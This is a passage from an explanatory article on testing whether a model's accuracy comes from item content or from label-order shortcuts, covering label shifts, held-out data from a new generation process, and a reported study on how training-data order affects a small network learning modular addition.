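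Shifting the labels is more useful on the runs of 20. The repeat-last predictor's answers match 95% of the unshifted labels and 100% of the labels shifted by one place, because each answer copies the previous label. A model that reads the items should agree best with the unshifted labels. But the content reader would be expected to score about 59% after a one-place shift, barely below its original 60%, so the test would rarely confirm that it reads the items.

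Harris proves that a version without wrap-around keeps false alarms below the chosen rate if one of the series is stationary, meaning the process that produces it doesn't change over time. In simulations with unrelated series, this version gave 10 false alarms in 1,000 trials, where the guaranteed limit was 50. When the series were linked, it detected the link in 869 of 1,000 trials.

The wrap-around version of Liang and colleagues also requires the dependence within each series to fade with distance. They tested for a link between 100-day stretches of Nvidia and AMD share prices from unrelated periods. The test gave far too many false alarms on the prices, which drift for months, but worked well on the daily percentage changes. An alternating sequence is an extreme violation of the same condition, because its first label determines its two-hundredth.

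If the tester has only one set of answers to the alternating test, shuffling or shifting the labels won't show whether the score came from the content or the order. The tester has to run the model again on data with a different order.

### New data from a different process

The most thorough check is to test the model on data from a held-out generation process, in which a different person or procedure chose the items, labels and order. This can expose shortcuts nobody has thought of.

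Setting aside part of the original data is not enough to expose an order shortcut. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* recommends both a lockbox, which is data that nobody touches until the final evaluation, and external validation, which applies the model to a different data set. A lockbox prevents developers from tuning the model to the test, but if the original list alternates, a stretch of it in the lockbox alternates too. Cross-validation has the same limit. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* acknowledges that its own cross-validation measures how well results predict new people in the same data set, not in independently collected data.

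For the invented test, the tester could have a colleague collect 200 new items from another source, tossing a coin before choosing each one to decide which label it should have. The alternation predictor then falls to 50%, and the content reader stays near 60% if the new items are equally difficult.

That condition matters because a model may also do worse on new data when the items are harder. The tester can separate the two causes by changing the items and the order one at a time. The table shows the expected results for the model that alternates on half of the items, assuming that when it uses content it is right 60% of the time on the original items and 55% on the new ones.

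| Items | Alternating order | Coin-toss order |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 55% |
| New | 77.5% | 52.5% |

The new order costs the model 25 points and the new items 2.5. A tester who ran only the original test and the completely new one would see a drop of 27.5 points and not know why. (With 200 items, the 2.5-point difference would be far too small to detect.)

A new process still shares some features with the old one. If both collections contain exactly 100 of each label, a model that keeps a tally of labels can improve its accuracy on both. If the same software prepares the files for both, it may leave the same trace in the file length. The new order should also follow a different kind of rule from any in the training data. A model trained on alternating lists and on long runs could learn to recognise either pattern within a few items, so testing it on runs of a new length would prove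 little. An AABB order and an order set by coin tosses would be better choices.

### When the training order teaches the task

A model's accuracy can also depend on the order of its training data even when the test has no shortcut. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a small neural network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 9,973. The training set had 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, and the test used a million other pairs. LeDoux trained the network on the same training pairs in four different orders, for up to 5,000 passes through the data.

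| Order of the training pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, same on every pass | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| Random, but the same on every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| Reshuffled on every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the correct answer | 0.01% after 5,000 passes |

Guessing would score 0.01%. The reshuffled network had memorised its training pairs but could not add new ones.

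LeDoux explains the difference by the way each training step affects the next. Suppose the network trains on a batch of examples A and then on a batch B. The first step changes its parameters θ, so the correction calculated for B is approximately

∇L_B(θ) − η H_B(θ) ∇L_A(θ).

Here ∇L_A and ∇L_B are the gradients of the error on each batch, η is the training step size, and H_B describes how the gradient for B changes as the parameters move. The second term depends on which batch came before. According to LeDoux, these terms point in different directions and cancel over time when the order changes on every pass, but they add up when it stays the same.

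The network's internal representation of the numbers gives some direct evidence that it picked up the order. With the sorted pairs, this representation was organised around a frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. The same frequency appeared in all six runs, although each had different random starting values and a different sample of pairs. Nothing in a single training pair would favour that frequency.

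The network gets each test pair on its own, and none of the pairs was in its training set, so it can reach 99.5% only by adding correctly. Reshuffling the test would not change that score, so the effect of training order is not a shortcut like the alternation predictor's. A tester who finds that accuracy depends on the training order therefore still has to change the test order before concluding that the model relies on a shortcut.

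The result comes from one independent researcher and one kind of arithmetic. LeDoux ran the reshuffled order with only one set of random starting values, and the sorted order reached high accuracy in five of six runs. In a smaller version of the task, where the network saw about a quarter of all possible pairs, the reshuffled order also worked, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster. LeDoux suggests that a fixed random order helps here because almost any repeated order of these numbers contains regular cycles useful for this kind of addition. He says it might not help on tasks without that property.
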